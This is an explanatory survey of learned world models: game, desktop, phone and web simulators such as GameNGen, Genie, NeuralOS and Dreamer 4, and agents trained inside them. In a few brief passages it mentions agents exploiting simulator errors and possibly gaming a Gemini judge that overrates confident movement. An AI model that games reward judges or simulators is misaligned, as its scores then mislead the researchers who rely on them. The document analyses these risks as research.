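Later simulators use a web browser to draw the screen. In *Code2World*, Zheng, Zhong and colleagues (2026) trained a model with 8 billion parameters to predict the next phone screen from the current one and write it as HTML, the language of web pages. A browser then turns the HTML into an image with sharp text and properly aligned buttons. The HTML describes only how one screen looks and contains no working app, so the model has to write a new page after every tap.

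Recordings of phone use rarely include such code, so Zheng and colleagues had GPT-5 write HTML for existing screenshots. They rendered each result and compared it with the original. If the two were not similar enough, GPT-5 received both images and corrected its code. This produced more than 80,000 examples. The HTML replaces photographs with labels such as "[IMG: Red Shoe]", so an agent can find the shoe by reading its label but gets no practice in recognizing one in a photograph.

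After supervised training on these examples, the model was then trained by reinforcement learning with GRPO. One reward measures how closely the rendered screen matches the real next screen, allowing for the missing pictures. The other measures whether the change makes sense given the agent's action. Judge models give both rewards, without the program-based checks that the Qwen Team used. A wrong screen can score well on the second reward because the judge does not see the real result.

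The simulator also receives the agent's task, as WMA does. A real phone responds to a tap the same way whatever its user wants to do, but a simulator given the task could learn to favour screens that fit that task.

In *Generative Visual Code Mobile World Models*, Koh, Han and colleagues (2026) use the same approach in gWorld, which has versions with 8 and 32 billion parameters. They argue that it suits models that read both images and text, because these have already learned to write accurate text and were trained on a lot of web code. The Qwen Team's model can also write an Android screen as HTML. In one example, the agent taps "Buy Now", and the model writes the checkout panel that should appear.

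Like a single accessibility tree, a single screenshot leaves out data the app stores but does not display. *GUI-CC* (2026), a benchmark for the consistency of screen simulators, includes two prompts for the simulator MobileWorld-html-8B. Both are used to generate the next screen as HTML from the current screenshot and a description of the action. The second can also include earlier screenshots and actions, so a product the agent added to the basket three screens ago can still appear at checkout.

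## How does a video model become a playable game or desktop?

A video model can become a playable game if it generates frames in a loop. It takes the most recent frames and key presses, generates the next frame, adds that frame to its own input and repeats. An ordinary video generator can work on all the frames of a clip together, but a playable one has to make them in order because later frames depend on keys the player has not yet pressed. It also has to produce many frames a second, even while the player stands still, whereas a phone simulator can wait for a tap and then write one screen.

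### Doom at 20 frames a second

In *Diffusion Models Are Real-Time Game Engines*, Valevski, Leviathan and colleagues (2024) built GameNGen, a simulator of the 1993 shooting game Doom. They needed tens of millions of frames with the matching key presses, more than they could collect from human players, so they used PPO to train an agent to play Doom and recorded its play from its first random moves onwards. They trained GameNGen on 70 million examples from these recordings.

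Valevski and colleagues started with Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open model that makes pictures from text descriptions, and replaced its text input with key presses. The model generates each new frame from the last 64 frames and actions. It has no access to the game's program, which stores the position of every enemy.

Stable Diffusion is a *diffusion model*, like the one that draws phone screens in ViMo. During training, a program adds random noise to a real frame, anywhere from a faint grain to so much that nothing of the frame is visible, and the network tries to restore the original. A game simulator also gets the frames and actions that came before. Alonso, Jelley and colleagues (2024), in *Diffusion for World Modeling*, trained their simulator, DIAMOND, to minimize

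‖D(noisy next frame, noise level, past frames, past actions) − real next frame‖²

D is the network's restored frame, and the formula sums the squared differences over all pixels. To generate a new frame, the network starts from pure noise and removes some of it in each of several passes. If the past frames show a corridor and the action is "forward", the network produces a view of the same corridor from a little further along.

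One denoising pass is often too few. In the Atari game Boxing, the agent controls the white boxer, so the simulator receives that boxer's next move as input, but the black boxer could move to either of two positions. The average of the two possible frames has the smallest expected squared error, so a single pass draws the black boxer as a blur. With several passes, the noise left after the first shifts the picture slightly towards one position, and the later passes sharpen it. Alonso and colleagues chose three passes.

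GameNGen takes 10 milliseconds per pass on one Google TPU chip, plus another 10 to turn the result into a full-size picture. With four passes, it produces a frame every 50 milliseconds, or 20 a second. Stable Diffusion usually needs dozens of passes, but using more than four brought no improvement for Doom. Valevski and colleagues suspect this is because the game's pictures are all of one kind and the previous frames already determine most of the next one.

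### Small errors feed back

During training, the model sees past frames from a recording, which contain no mistakes, but during play it has to work from frames it generated itself. If one frame is slightly blurred, the model may copy the blur into the next and add more, and soon its input no longer resembles the recordings. Without a correction for this, GameNGen's picture broke down after 20 to 30 frames, little more than a second, even though the player in the test was standing still.

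Valevski and colleagues fixed this by adding a random amount of noise to the past frames during training. They gave the model the noise level and still required the correct next frame. This noise is separate from the noise that diffusion removes from the frame being generated, because it goes on the earlier frames that the model uses as a guide. Copying the noisy frames would produce errors, so the model learns to repair them. It keeps this ability during play, even when its input contains no added noise.

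Repairing inherited error limits how much accumulates. Suppose each new frame adds one unit of error. If the model also copies all the error from the previous frame, the total reaches 60 units after 60 frames, or three seconds. If it instead repairs half of the inherited error at each frame, the total never exceeds 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 2 units.

Alonso and colleagues reduced drift by changing what the network predicts. An older form of diffusion trains the network to identify the noise instead of the picture. When the input is almost all noise, simply returning it is nearly correct, so the network learns little about how to begin a picture. With ten or fewer passes per frame, simulations of the game Breakout made this way soon decayed. DIAMOND's network learns to predict the clean frame when the noise is heavy, and its picture stayed stable for 1,000 frames, even with one pass per frame.

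A simulator can produce a stable picture that is still wrong. When Valevski and colleagues gave GameNGen the key presses from a real session, its frames often departed from the real ones after a few steps, because small differences in the player's speed added up. Ten raters still had trouble telling the two apart. Shown short clips of the simulation and the real game side by side, they picked the real one 58% of the time for 1.6-second clips and 60% for 3.2-second clips. With clips from 5 to 10 minutes into a session, they were right 50% of the time, the same as guessing. The researchers, who knew the simulator's weaknesses, could often identify the real game within seconds. Clips this short also can't show whether a door that the player opened a minute earlier is still open.

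### Forgetting what is off the screen

At 20 frames a second, 64 frames cover 3.2 seconds. This is enough for much of Doom because the screen always shows the player's health, ammunition and weapons. The model has to infer the rest. For example, it can use the ammunition count to infer whether the player has already cleared a room of enemies. These inferences can be wrong. If the player keeps shooting at nothing, an enemy may appear, because enemies were usually present when the agent in the recordings shot.

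Showing the model four past frames instead of one reduced the squared pixel error by about a quarter, but going from four to 64 reduced the error by only about another 2%. Valevski and colleagues concluded that a longer memory would probably require a different design or training method.

DIAMOND has the same problem in three dimensions. Alonso and colleagues trained a version of it on 87 hours of people playing one map of the shooting game Counter-Strike: Global Offensive. It runs at 10 frames a second on a consumer graphics card. If the player walks up to a wall until it fills the view, the model may lose the player's location and generate a different part of the map, or a different weapon. It also lets the player jump again in mid-air. The people in the recordings rarely tried this, so the training data contained few examples of the real game ignoring a second jump. Similarly, no recording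 in the ticket example showed anyone paying before choosing a tariff.

Even a few wrong pixels can matter to an agent. Alonso and colleagues compared DIAMOND with IRIS, an earlier simulator that compresses each frame into a short series of codes. In the Atari game Asterix, IRIS showed the same object as an enemy in one frame, a reward in the next, then an enemy again. An agent practising in that simulation can't easily learn which objects to collect and which to avoid. DIAMOND, trained on the same recordings, kept the objects consistent in the examples shown.

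### Finding the actions in unlabelled video

The Doom and Counter-Strike recordings include every key press, but most game videos on the internet do not. Bruce, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Genie*, found a way to train on video alone. Their system at Google DeepMind works out a small set of *latent actions*, meaning actions that nobody has labelled, from the changes between frames:

1. An encoder looks at the frames so far and the next frame, and summarizes the change as one of eight codes.
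2. A decoder receives the earlier frames and the code, but not the next frame, and tries to reconstruct it.
3. Training adjusts both to reduce the error in the reconstruction.

A choice among eight codes carries only three bits, far too little to describe a picture, so the code is most useful if it captures the main thing that the earlier frames don't determine. In a platform game, this is often whether the character runs, jumps or stops. But the codes aren't guaranteed to match the buttons, because encoding an enemy's surprising move also helps to reconstruct the next frame.

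A second model learns to predict each frame from the earlier frames and the codes. During play, the player replaces the encoder by choosing a number from 0 to 7. The player has to learn what each number does by trying it, but Bruce and colleagues found that its effect stayed the same from one picture to another.

Genie has about 11 billion parameters and learned from 30,000 hours of video of two-dimensional platform games. It can turn a single picture, including a photograph or a child-like sketch, into something that behaves like a platform game. It can therefore produce far more varied games than GameNGen, which can only imitate Doom.

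### From Genie 2 to Genie 4

Google DeepMind's later versions moved to three dimensions and ordinary controls:

| Version | Picture and sound | Controls | Length of a session |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genie (February 2024) | 2D, low resolution | Eight latent actions | Trained on clips of 16 frames |
| Genie 2 (December 2024) | 3D, 360p | Keyboard and mouse | Up to a minute, usually 10 to 20 seconds in the examples |
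| Genie 3 (August 2025) | 3D, 720p | Movement, and text prompts that change the world | Several minutes |
| Genie 4 (October 2026) | 3D, with sound | Keyboard, mouse and live text prompts | Around a minute |

*Genie 2* (Parker-Holder, Ball and colleagues, 2024) describes a diffusion model that generates compressed frames one at a time. The model can correctly redraw parts of a scene that leave the view and return. The full model was too slow for live play, so people played a faster version with poorer image quality. *Genie 2* includes examples of failures, such as a ghost appearing in a garden while the player does nothing. Engadget's *Google DeepMind's Genie 3 can dynamically alter the state* reports that Genie 2 often started to go wrong well before its one-minute limit.

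Genie 3 runs live at 24 frames a second, according to the abstract of the NeurIPS talk *Genie 3*. A player can type a change, such as new weather, and the model works it into the following frames. The Qwen Team similarly gives its text simulator plain-language instructions. In a blog post quoted by SiliconANGLE (2025), Genie 3's developers say that the model's visual memory reaches back about a minute, and that generating a world frame by frame is harder than generating a whole video because inaccuracies accumulate.

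Google announced Genie 4 on October 27, 2026. *Google's Genie 4 lets you build worlds that sound and move* (Gangwar, 2026) identifies it as the company's first real-time world model to generate audio, including footsteps, crowds and characters who talk to the player. Google DeepMind's *Genie 4* describes a new role for Gemini, the company's family of general-purpose models. Gemini Omni helps make appearance and behaviour realistic, while other Gemini models interpret the player's prompts and plan what happens next. In one robotics experiment, Gemini 4 Argon writes the steps of a task and passes them to Genie 4 as captions during the simulation, so the frame generator doesn't have to work out the whole sequence of events itself.

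A Genie 4 session lasts only around a minute, less than the several minutes reported for Genie 3. Google DeepMind says that details can change and objects can fail to persist, especially in longer sessions, after several complicated prompts or as the player moves around. Its list of unsolved problems also includes complex interactions between several characters, exact copies of real places and accurate sound. *Google's Genie 4 creates worlds you can walk through* (Popular AI, 2026) asks whether the system maintains a reliable world or mainly predicts how it should look next. The drift that Google DeepMind acknowledges suggests the second, at least in part. The company's demonstrations can't settle the question because they are shortened recordings without measurements of how often objects change.

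### A desktop without an operating system

*NeuralOS* (Rivard, Sun and colleagues, 2025) applies frame generation to a Linux desktop with a file manager, a rubbish bin, a terminal and the Firefox browser. The simulator receives mouse movements, clicks and key presses and draws the screen 18 times a second on one H100 graphics processor, without running an operating system.

Simulating a desktop requires a longer memory than simulating Doom. A double-click on Firefox may take 30 frames to have any effect, and a folder should still exist long after its window has closed. NeuralOS therefore uses two networks. A recurrent network keeps track of what is open by carrying a fixed-size summary from each frame to the next, and a diffusion model draws the screen from that summary.

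Rivard and colleagues also adapted DIAMOND to the desktop and gave it 64 past frames as input. Its picture collapsed after the first window opened. Extra training against drift let it recover from these collapses, but it still could not open a program. After the same two days of training, NeuralOS could open and close one program, though not yet the file manager.

Mouse input is harder to model than a game's few buttons because a screen of 512 by 384 pixels has nearly 200,000 possible cursor positions. An early version drew the cursor an average of 130 pixels too far to one side. Giving the diffusion model a map marking the cursor's position reduced the error to 1.6 pixels.

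In the recordings, an AI agent that moved the cursor to a window's close button nearly always clicked it, so the simulator also wrongly learned to close the window as soon as the cursor approached. Rivard and colleagues corrected this by adding a large amount of random mouse and keyboard activity, in which the cursor often passes over a button without a click. To limit drift, they replaced the latest real frame with one the model had generated in 5% of training cases.

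A simulator can learn from made-up recordings. Rivard and colleagues pasted a Doom icon onto desktop screenshots and joined them to clips of the game. Their model, NeuralOS, learned to simulate opening, playing and closing Doom, although the computer they recorded didn't have the game installed.

When the screen changed substantially, such as when a program opened, NeuralOS predicted the right kind of change 37.7% of the time, compared with 1.4% for always choosing the most common kind. Some mismatches were only differences in timing, since a real window may take a few frames more or less to close.

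### Why text and files are harder than scenery

To test the simulator's memory, Rivard and colleagues created a folder, closed the file manager and opened it again later. After 256 frames, about 17 seconds, the folder was there in 62% of cases. When they had not created one, a folder appeared in only 2%. The summary therefore holds some information for longer than the 64 frames used in training, but less reliably than a real computer, which keeps every folder on disk whether or not the screen shows it. The Doom model doesn't need to store the ammunition count in this way, because the previous frame shows it.

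Text also has to be exact, which is why Luo and colleagues separated the words from the picture in ViMo. On a desktop, one wrong letter in a file path leads to a different file or to none. If a simulator drew 99% of characters correctly and its errors were independent, a 40-character line would be entirely correct only 67% of the time. NeuralOS is well short of this accuracy. It can't reliably show the characters someone has typed in the terminal, and the free disk space it displays fluctuates for no reason.

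Training does little to correct such errors, because the loss counts every pixel and letters cover only a small part of the screen. *Neural Computers* (Zhuge, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) shows this problem in the software that compresses frames for its model. The software blurred very small terminal text but kept text of ordinary size sharp. Image-quality scores stayed high despite the blurring because most of the screen was background.

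A successor to NeuralOS from Meta AI and the Saudi university KAUST starts from a large video model, Wan2.1. One version imitates desktops and another terminals. The desktop version placed the cursor correctly 98.7% of the time after training with explicit images of the cursor. It learned more from about 110 hours of an AI agent pursuing goals than from 1,400 hours of random activity, so random recordings may be better as a supplement than as the main source of training data.

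The terminal version receives the first frame and a written description of the session, then generates about five seconds of video. In a test on scripted sessions, it got 54% of characters right and reproduced 31% of lines exactly, which is too inaccurate for an agent to work from safely. The larger and newer Genie 4 also has trouble with text. Google DeepMind says clear lettering often appears only if the words are in the description of the world, so a simulated railway site would need its fares written into the prompt.

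If someone types a sum into a terminal, the simulator has to work out the answer as well as draw it. The terminal model of Zhuge and colleagues got 4 of 100 arithmetic problems right. Google's video generator Veo 3.1 got 2, and OpenAI's Sora 2 got 71, possibly because another model worked out the answers first. When Zhuge and colleagues rewrote the prompts to give their model more help, its score rose to 83%. They do not take this as evidence that it had learned arithmetic, because a rewritten prompt can contain the answer, leaving the model only to draw it.

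All these tests used recorded or scripted input. Neither version has yet been tested with an agent that reads the generated screen to choose its next action.

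## What have agents learned inside generated games?

Agents trained in generated games have learned to play Atari games, control simulated robots and, in a small share of attempts, mine diamonds in Minecraft. Researchers tested each of these agents in the environment that its simulator imitated. Google DeepMind has also trained an agent in worlds made by Genie 3, but tested it only in other Genie 3 worlds.

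### Two hours of Atari

*Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari* (Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues, 2019) introduced SimPLe, which trains an agent inside a video model. The agent first plays the real game, and the model learns from these recordings to predict the next frame and the points scored. The agent then practises on predicted frames with PPO. This cycle repeats until the agent has taken 100,000 actions in the real game, or about two hours of play. On most of the 26 games tested, SimPLe did better than the leading methods without a simulator, given the same amount of real play.

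These 26 games, with the same limit on real play, became a standard test called Atari 100k. Researchers put the games on a common scale:

normalized score = (agent's score − random score) / (human score − random score)

On a scale where random play scores 0 and a human reference player scores 1, SimPLe averages 0.33. The agent trained in DIAMOND, the diffusion simulator of Alonso and colleagues, averages 1.46, which was a record for agents trained entirely in a learned simulator. It beat the human player on only 11 of the 26 games, so a few very high scores pulled up its average.

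Both systems keep collecting real play as the agent improves, so the simulator can learn about situations that a beginner never reaches. This is a useful safeguard, because in 2018 an agent trained in a simulated version of Doom learned to exploit the simulator's errors.

### Practising without pictures

SimPLe and DIAMOND generate an image for every imagined step because their agents take images as input. Dreamer, which Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues introduced in *Dream to Control* (2019), trains its agent in imagination without generating images. One network compresses each real frame into a short list of numbers, called the internal state. Another predicts the next state and the reward from the current state and the action. The policy takes the state as input, so an imagined rollout is a series of these states. Researchers can convert the states back into images to see what the agent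 is practising on.

During real play, the first network compresses each frame, so the policy gets the same kind of input it had when practising. Short lists take much less computation to predict than pictures, and the agent can practise on many rollouts at once. But the compression may drop a small detail that matters, as IRIS seems to have done with the enemies and rewards in Asterix.

The first Dreamer learned to control simulated robots from camera images. The third version was trained on Minecraft, a game in which players gather materials and make tools in a world of blocks. Mining a diamond requires an iron pickaxe, which the player can make only after making wooden and stone tools and smelting iron. According to *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), every Dreamer run found at least one diamond within 100 million steps, while none of the comparison methods did. By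 the end of training, the agent found diamonds in 0.4% of its games.

At Minecraft's 20 steps a second, 100 million steps is about 1,400 hours of real play. The task was also easier for the agent than for a human player, because the agent received a readout of what it was carrying and used simplified commands for making tools.

### Diamonds from recordings alone

Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025), in *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, set a harder condition for Dreamer 4 by not letting it play the real game before the final test. It had to learn from 2,541 hours of Minecraft recordings that OpenAI had collected from paid players. The recordings include video, key presses, mouse movements and a log of events such as mining a piece of wood. Dreamer 4 also had to use the mouse and keyboard as a person does, including when it made tools in the game's menus.

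The training has three phases:

1. **Learning to predict the game.** One network compresses each frame from 691,200 colour values to 8,192 numbers. A diffusion model then learns to predict the next compressed frame from earlier ones and the player's actions.
2. **Imitating the players.** The researchers add a policy, which learns to copy the recorded actions, and a reward predictor, which learns to recognize when a task is complete. Both read the simulator's internal state.
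3. **Practising in the simulator.** The policy chooses actions, the simulator predicts what follows and the reward predictor scores it. Each rollout starts from a recorded situation, as in the branched rollouts of Janner and colleagues.

In the third phase, a critic estimates the reward beyond the end of the rollout. Training makes an action more likely if it turned out better than the critic estimated and less likely if it turned out worse. The size of the difference doesn't matter, so tasks with large rewards don't dominate training. A penalty also keeps the policy close to the earlier version that was trained to imitate people, which probably helps keep the agent in situations where the simulator was trained on plenty of examples.

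Delayed rewards lose value quickly in this setup. The discount factor is 0.997, so a reward 231 actions away, or about 11.5 seconds of play, counts for half as much as an immediate one. An experienced human takes about 20 minutes and 24,000 actions to find a diamond, by which point the reward would count for practically nothing. Hafner and colleagues therefore had to give the agent goals it could reach sooner. They trained it on 20 short tasks, such as mining iron ore or making a furnace, and during the test they led it through a fixed list of 25 instructions that ended with mining diamonds.

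They also took two precautions against an overly favourable simulator. In half of the training sequences, the player completes a task, but they trained the simulator only on the other half, a random sample of all play. The simulator also doesn't receive the agent's task as input, unlike the phone simulator of Zheng and colleagues.

### How often Dreamer 4 succeeded

In testing, Dreamer 4 played 1,000 one-hour games in the real Minecraft, each starting in a random world with an empty inventory. It found diamonds in seven of them (0.7%). In those seven games, it took 20.7 minutes on average to reach the first diamond, about as long as an experienced human needs. The website for *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* has uncut videos of the agent in the real game.

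Several other agents took the same test. The table gives the percentage of games in which each one obtained the item:

| Agent | Stone pickaxe | Iron ingot | Iron pickaxe | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VPT, OpenAI's earlier imitation agent | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Imitation from scratch | 53.8 | 4.3 | 0.6 | 0 |
| Imitation, starting from the language and image model Gemma 3 | 76.7 | 22.5 | 11.2 | 0 |
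| Imitation, starting from the simulator | 89.4 | 27.8 | 16.9 | 0 |
| Dreamer 4, with practice in the simulator | 90.1 | 39.5 | 29.0 | 0.7 |

The last two rows isolate the effect of imagined practice, because Dreamer 4 is the same agent as in the row above, with the third phase added. Practice raised the success rate for the iron pickaxe from 16.9% to 29.0%. That is a difference of 121 games, far too large to be chance. It also cut the average time to make one from 17.0 minutes to 13.3. The evidence for diamonds is weaker. If the two agents were equally good, Dreamer 4 would still get all seven diamonds in about one of every 128 such tests.

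Practice made little difference on tasks the agent could already do. Both agents collected wood in over 99% of games, and the success rate for cobblestone was slightly lower after practice, at 95.9% compared with 97.2%.

The simulator's network also gave the agent a better starting point for imitating people. An agent that started from this network and only imitated people, without practicing in imagined rollouts, made an iron pickaxe in 16.9% of games, compared with 0.6% for one that learned to imitate people from scratch. Learning to predict the game had apparently taught the network a lot about what matters in it. Starting from the simulator's network accounts for 16.3 percentage points of Dreamer 4's lead over imitation from scratch, and imagined practice accounts for the other 12.1.

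The agent depended heavily on being told which task to do next. When Hafner and colleagues removed the task input from the imitation agent that started from the simulator, its success rate at obtaining an iron pickaxe fell from 16.9% to 0.1%. Dreamer 4 learned how to carry out the steps towards a diamond, but the researchers supplied their order. It found a diamond in only about one in 41 of the games in which it obtained an iron pickaxe.

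The task input also complicates the comparison with VPT, which receives none. A fairer comparison is with an agent trained from scratch to imitate the paid players without being told the task. It made a stone pickaxe in 8.8% of games, compared with zero for VPT. VPT had learned mostly from 270,000 hours of YouTube videos, for which another model estimated the players' key presses, so having accurate records of the actions may help more than having a hundred times as much video.

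Real practice has taken agents further. The experiments that reached diamonds used very different amounts of it:

| Agent | Recordings of people | Own practice in the real game | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT with reinforcement learning | 2,500 hours, plus 270,000 hours from the web | 194,000 hours | Diamonds and diamond pickaxes |
| Dreamer 3 | None | 1,400 hours | Diamonds in 0.4% of games |
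| Dreamer 4 | 2,541 hours | None | Diamonds in 0.7% of games |

The rates for Dreamer 3 and Dreamer 4 are not directly comparable because the two agents had different controls and different views of the game. Hafner and colleagues also did not train a copy of Dreamer 4 in the real game for as many steps as the original practised in the simulator, so it is unclear how much the simulator's errors reduced the agent's performance.

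### How good the Minecraft simulator was

A person tested the simulator itself by playing inside it and attempting 16 tasks, such as building a wall, riding a boat and using a furnace. The player completed 14, compared with 5 in Oasis, an earlier Minecraft simulator. After someone placed a few blocks in Oasis, it tended to add a large structure that nobody had built. An agent practising there might learn that placing a few blocks is enough to build a whole wall.

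Dreamer 4's simulator runs at 21 frames a second on one H100 graphics processor, but its memory covers only the last 9.6 seconds. Items in the player's inventory are sometimes unclear or turn into something else. This is a serious weakness in a game about making tools, because the agent has to track whether it has three iron ingots or two.

The simulator needed surprisingly few recordings with known actions. Hafner and colleagues trained versions on all the video but gave them the key presses and mouse movements for only part of it. Including the actions for 100 hours of video improved pixel accuracy 85% as much as including them all. Another version was given actions only for Minecraft's ordinary landscapes, and was trained on the game's other two regions, the lava-filled Nether and the End, using video without actions. It still achieved 76% of the possible improvement in those two regions.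 A small set of recordings with known actions can therefore be enough to let the player know what each control does, which players of the first Genie had to discover for themselves.

These tests measured predicted frames, and the agent that found diamonds learned from recordings that included every action. The researchers also trained the simulator on 180 hours of robot video, after which people could steer a simulated robot to pick up objects or flip a bowl. They did not train a robot policy in it, so this demonstrates only the simulator.

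### SIMA 2 in Genie 3's worlds

Genie 3's worlds would give an agent far more variety than a simulator of Minecraft. *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes a Google DeepMind agent that uses these worlds in two ways. The agent is a version of Gemini that takes the screen as input and outputs keyboard and mouse commands. It learned mainly from recordings of people playing commercial games, then through reinforcement learning in real games and research environments.

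In the first experiment, SIMA 2 had no training in Genie 3. The researchers placed it in realistic generated streets and landscapes, where it could often find its way to a named object. They present this as a qualitative demonstration and give no success rate. SIMA 2 learned in real games and then performed in generated ones, which is the opposite direction of transfer from Dreamer 4's.

In the second experiment, SIMA 2 did train in Genie 3. It practised in city settings, on tasks such as finding a lollipop in a sweet shop. A Gemini model scored a video of each attempt from 0 to 100, with 50 counting as success, and the agent trained on these scored attempts. Its scores rose on nearly all the practice tasks, often by 25 points or more. The researchers then tested it in natural settings it had not practised in, on tasks such as reaching a red mushroom. It outscored the original agent on most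 of these tasks too.

The SIMA Team calls this a preliminary example. The improvement in natural settings suggests that the agent learned more than the layout of particular streets. But the same simulator generated both sets of worlds, and the scores came from the kind of judge the agent had trained to satisfy. If the judge tends to overrate a confident walk in roughly the right direction, the agent could raise its score in both settings by learning to walk that way. The researchers did use a small set of attempts to adjust the judge's instructions to agree with human preferences.

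The paper reports no test in a real game after this training. The team had kept the Viking survival game ASKA and a set of Minecraft tasks out of SIMA 2's main training, and it had programs that check success from on-screen text or the game's internal data. Running the agent on these tasks before and after its practice in Genie 3 would have shown whether the practice carried over to real games.

SIMA 2 improved in ASKA by practising in the real game. By the Gemini judge's scores, it at first succeeded on less than a quarter of a fixed set of tasks, but after several rounds of practice it passed all of them. In a further run, Gemini also chose the tasks, and the resulting agent got much further through the game than the original, building a shelter within an hour. This is good evidence that an agent can learn from attempts that another model scores, but not evidence about generated worlds,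 because the real game determined the results of the agent's actions.

Genie 3's controls also limited what SIMA 2 could practise. Genie 3 offered only camera movement and one general "interact" button, so Hafner and colleagues left it out of their comparison of Minecraft simulators. Those controls are enough to walk to a mushroom, but making a pickaxe requires moving particular items around a menu. The SIMA 2 tasks in Genie 3 were therefore mostly about navigation.

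### Demonstrations with Genie 4

Google DeepMind announced Genie 4 with improved physics and more natural human movement, which could make it better for training agents. In the company's robotics experiment with Gemini 4 Argon, a simulated humanoid robot plays draughts, but Gemini only guides the simulation and does not learn from it.

As Popular AI points out, such demonstrations don't establish that a robot trained in Genie 4 would do equally well outside it. A video of a robot moving a piece can look convincing even if the simulated forces and contacts are wrong, and a real robot's grip depends on them. To measure transfer, researchers would have to test the same robot or game agent on real tasks before and after it practised in Genie 4.

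An agent could also learn bad habits from objects that change while out of view. If a locked door were sometimes unlocked when the agent came back, the agent could learn to leave and return instead of looking for the key.

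## What happened when web agents were trained on imagined pages?

In four projects from 2025 and 2026, agents that trained on imagined web pages completed more tasks on working websites. The gains ranged from about 4 to 15 percentage points over the same agent without this training. Three projects used imagined sessions as examples for an agent to imitate. In the fourth, DynaWeb, the agent learned from them by trial and error.

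Most of the tests used either WebArena, which runs copies of websites locally, or *WebVoyager*, a set of 643 tasks on 15 live sites such as Amazon, GitHub and Google Maps. Live sites are more realistic, but *Token Efficient Task Execution via Application Behavior Modeling for Web Agents* (2026) points out that a task can become impossible when a site changes its content.

### Imagined sessions as examples to imitate

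*WebEvolver* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) improved an agent and its simulator together. Both started as Llama 3.3, an open model with 70 billion parameters. The agent attempted tasks from a set of 1,516 on live websites, Llama judged which attempts had succeeded, and the researchers trained the agent to imitate those. They also used the same sessions to train the simulator to predict the next page.

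This kind of practice on real websites stopped helping after the first round, which raised the agent's success rate on WebVoyager from 33.0% to 38.7%. The rate stayed at about that level for two more rounds. The researchers then had the agent retry its failed tasks in the simulator, with up to seven steps per attempt. Llama again picked out the successful attempts, and the researchers added them to the training data.

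The resulting agent scored 42.5% on WebVoyager. The 10% gain that Fang and colleagues report is relative, or about 18 more of the 473 tasks they used. On Mind2Web-Live, another test on live sites, the agent completed 12 of 53 tasks, compared with 8 or 9 after the rounds of real practice. Adding artificial sessions made without a simulator raised the WebVoyager score only to 39.0%, so the gain did not come from more examples alone.

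Fang and colleagues argue that invented pages do little harm in training, because the agent is learning to choose actions and does not need to predict pages perfectly. In one of their examples, the task is to find GitHub's most-starred machine-learning projects created since the start of 2023. The simulator had not been trained on clicks on the "Sort by" button, but it predicted the menu's options correctly. The agent practised the right clicks even though the simulator listed the wrong projects. The imagined session led to a project with 1,500 stars, while the top result on the real site had 48,900.

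When the agent also used the simulator to predict two steps ahead before each action, its WebVoyager score rose from 42.5% to 51.4%. Some of this improvement may have come from GPT-4o, which scored the predicted results.

*WebSynthesis* (2025) explores imagined pages more systematically, with a method called *Monte Carlo tree search*. The agent proposes at least three actions on a page, the simulator predicts where each would lead, and GPT-4 scores the results. The program then decides which branch to extend by choosing the one with the highest value of

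average score + ε × √(ln(visits to the parent page) / visits to this branch)

The first part favours branches that have gone well, and the second favours branches the program has rarely tried. The constant ε sets the balance between them.

The finished tree supplies two kinds of examples. Some follow a successful branch from start to finish. In others, the agent takes a wrong branch, goes back and takes the right one, which teaches it to recover from mistakes. To keep branches consistent, the program stores each predicted page under its web address and reuses it whenever another branch reaches that address. This could cause errors with a page such as a shopping basket, whose address stays the same when its contents change.

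The agent and the simulator were both versions of Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters. The researchers trained the agent on about 4,000 examples from the search and tested it on WebArena-Lite, a selection of 165 WebArena tasks. There are no results for the map tasks. On the other 134 tasks, the agent's success rate rose from 2.2% (3 tasks) to 14.9% (20 tasks). GPT-4 also completed 20 tasks on the four sites that both attempted. The published comparison ranks GPT-4 below the agent, with a success rate of 13.6%, but that figure includes map tasks.

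Imagined sessions did about as well as real ones in this test, with roughly half as many examples. An agent trained on 7,400 real WebArena sessions, from a project called OS-Genesis, completed 15 of the 134 tasks, while the *WebSynthesis* agent completed 13. When each agent was also trained on about 15,000 exercises in reading web pages, such as describing what a button does, both agents completed 20.

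Xiao and colleagues used WebWorld to produce 8,000 sessions. A language model first turned a specific task, such as booking a flight to London on March 15, into a vague one with no city or date. The agent pursued the vague task in the simulator, and the researchers' program then derived a specific task from the session. The agent attempted that new task, and the researchers kept the successful attempts. Basing each task on a session probably avoids many requests that the simulated site could not satisfy.

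Training on these sessions improved two sizes of Qwen3 on both WebArena and MiniWoB++:

| Agent | WebArena before | WebArena after | MiniWoB++ before | MiniWoB++ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 8 billion parameters | 9.8% | 20.7% | 49.4% | 59.3% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion parameters | 15.1% | 24.3% | 54.9% | 63.2% |

On WebArena, the larger agent came close to GPT-4o, which scored 26.6%. The gains varied widely between sites. The smaller agent's success rate rose from 5.0% to 23.3% on the discussion forum, but only from 17.1% to 20.7% on the shopping tasks. Both agents got slightly worse on the tasks labelled "others". The results do not include an agent trained on 8,000 real sessions, so we can't tell how much the simulator's errors hurt performance.

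Xiao and colleagues gained less from looking ahead than Fang and colleagues did. The largest gain Xiao and colleagues saw on MiniWoB++ was 3.2 points, with GPT-5 choosing between the predicted pages. They concluded that simulators are more useful for producing training data than for looking ahead.

### How DynaWeb's agent practised

An agent that imitates selected sessions learns only from successes. DynaWeb, published in January 2026, also lets the agent learn from its imagined failures. Ding and colleagues started with NNetNav, an agent based on the 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 and already trained to imitate recorded web sessions. Training then repeated this procedure:

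1. **Choose a starting point.** The program picks a page from a recorded session, either the first page or a later one.
2. **Imagine a session.** The agent acts in the simulator for at most five steps, or until the simulator predicts that the session has ended.
3. **Judge the result.** A model gives a reward of 1 for success or 0 for failure.
4. **Mix in real sessions.** The program replaces half of the imagined sessions, chosen at random, with successful recorded ones, which Ding and colleagues call expert trajectories.
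5. **Update the agent.** The training algorithm, a variant of GRPO, compares eight attempts at a time.

Short imagined sessions can cover the later parts of a task when they start partway through a session, as in the branched rollouts of Janner and colleagues. The limit on their length is unclear because the experiment's description gives five steps and the list of training settings gives ten.

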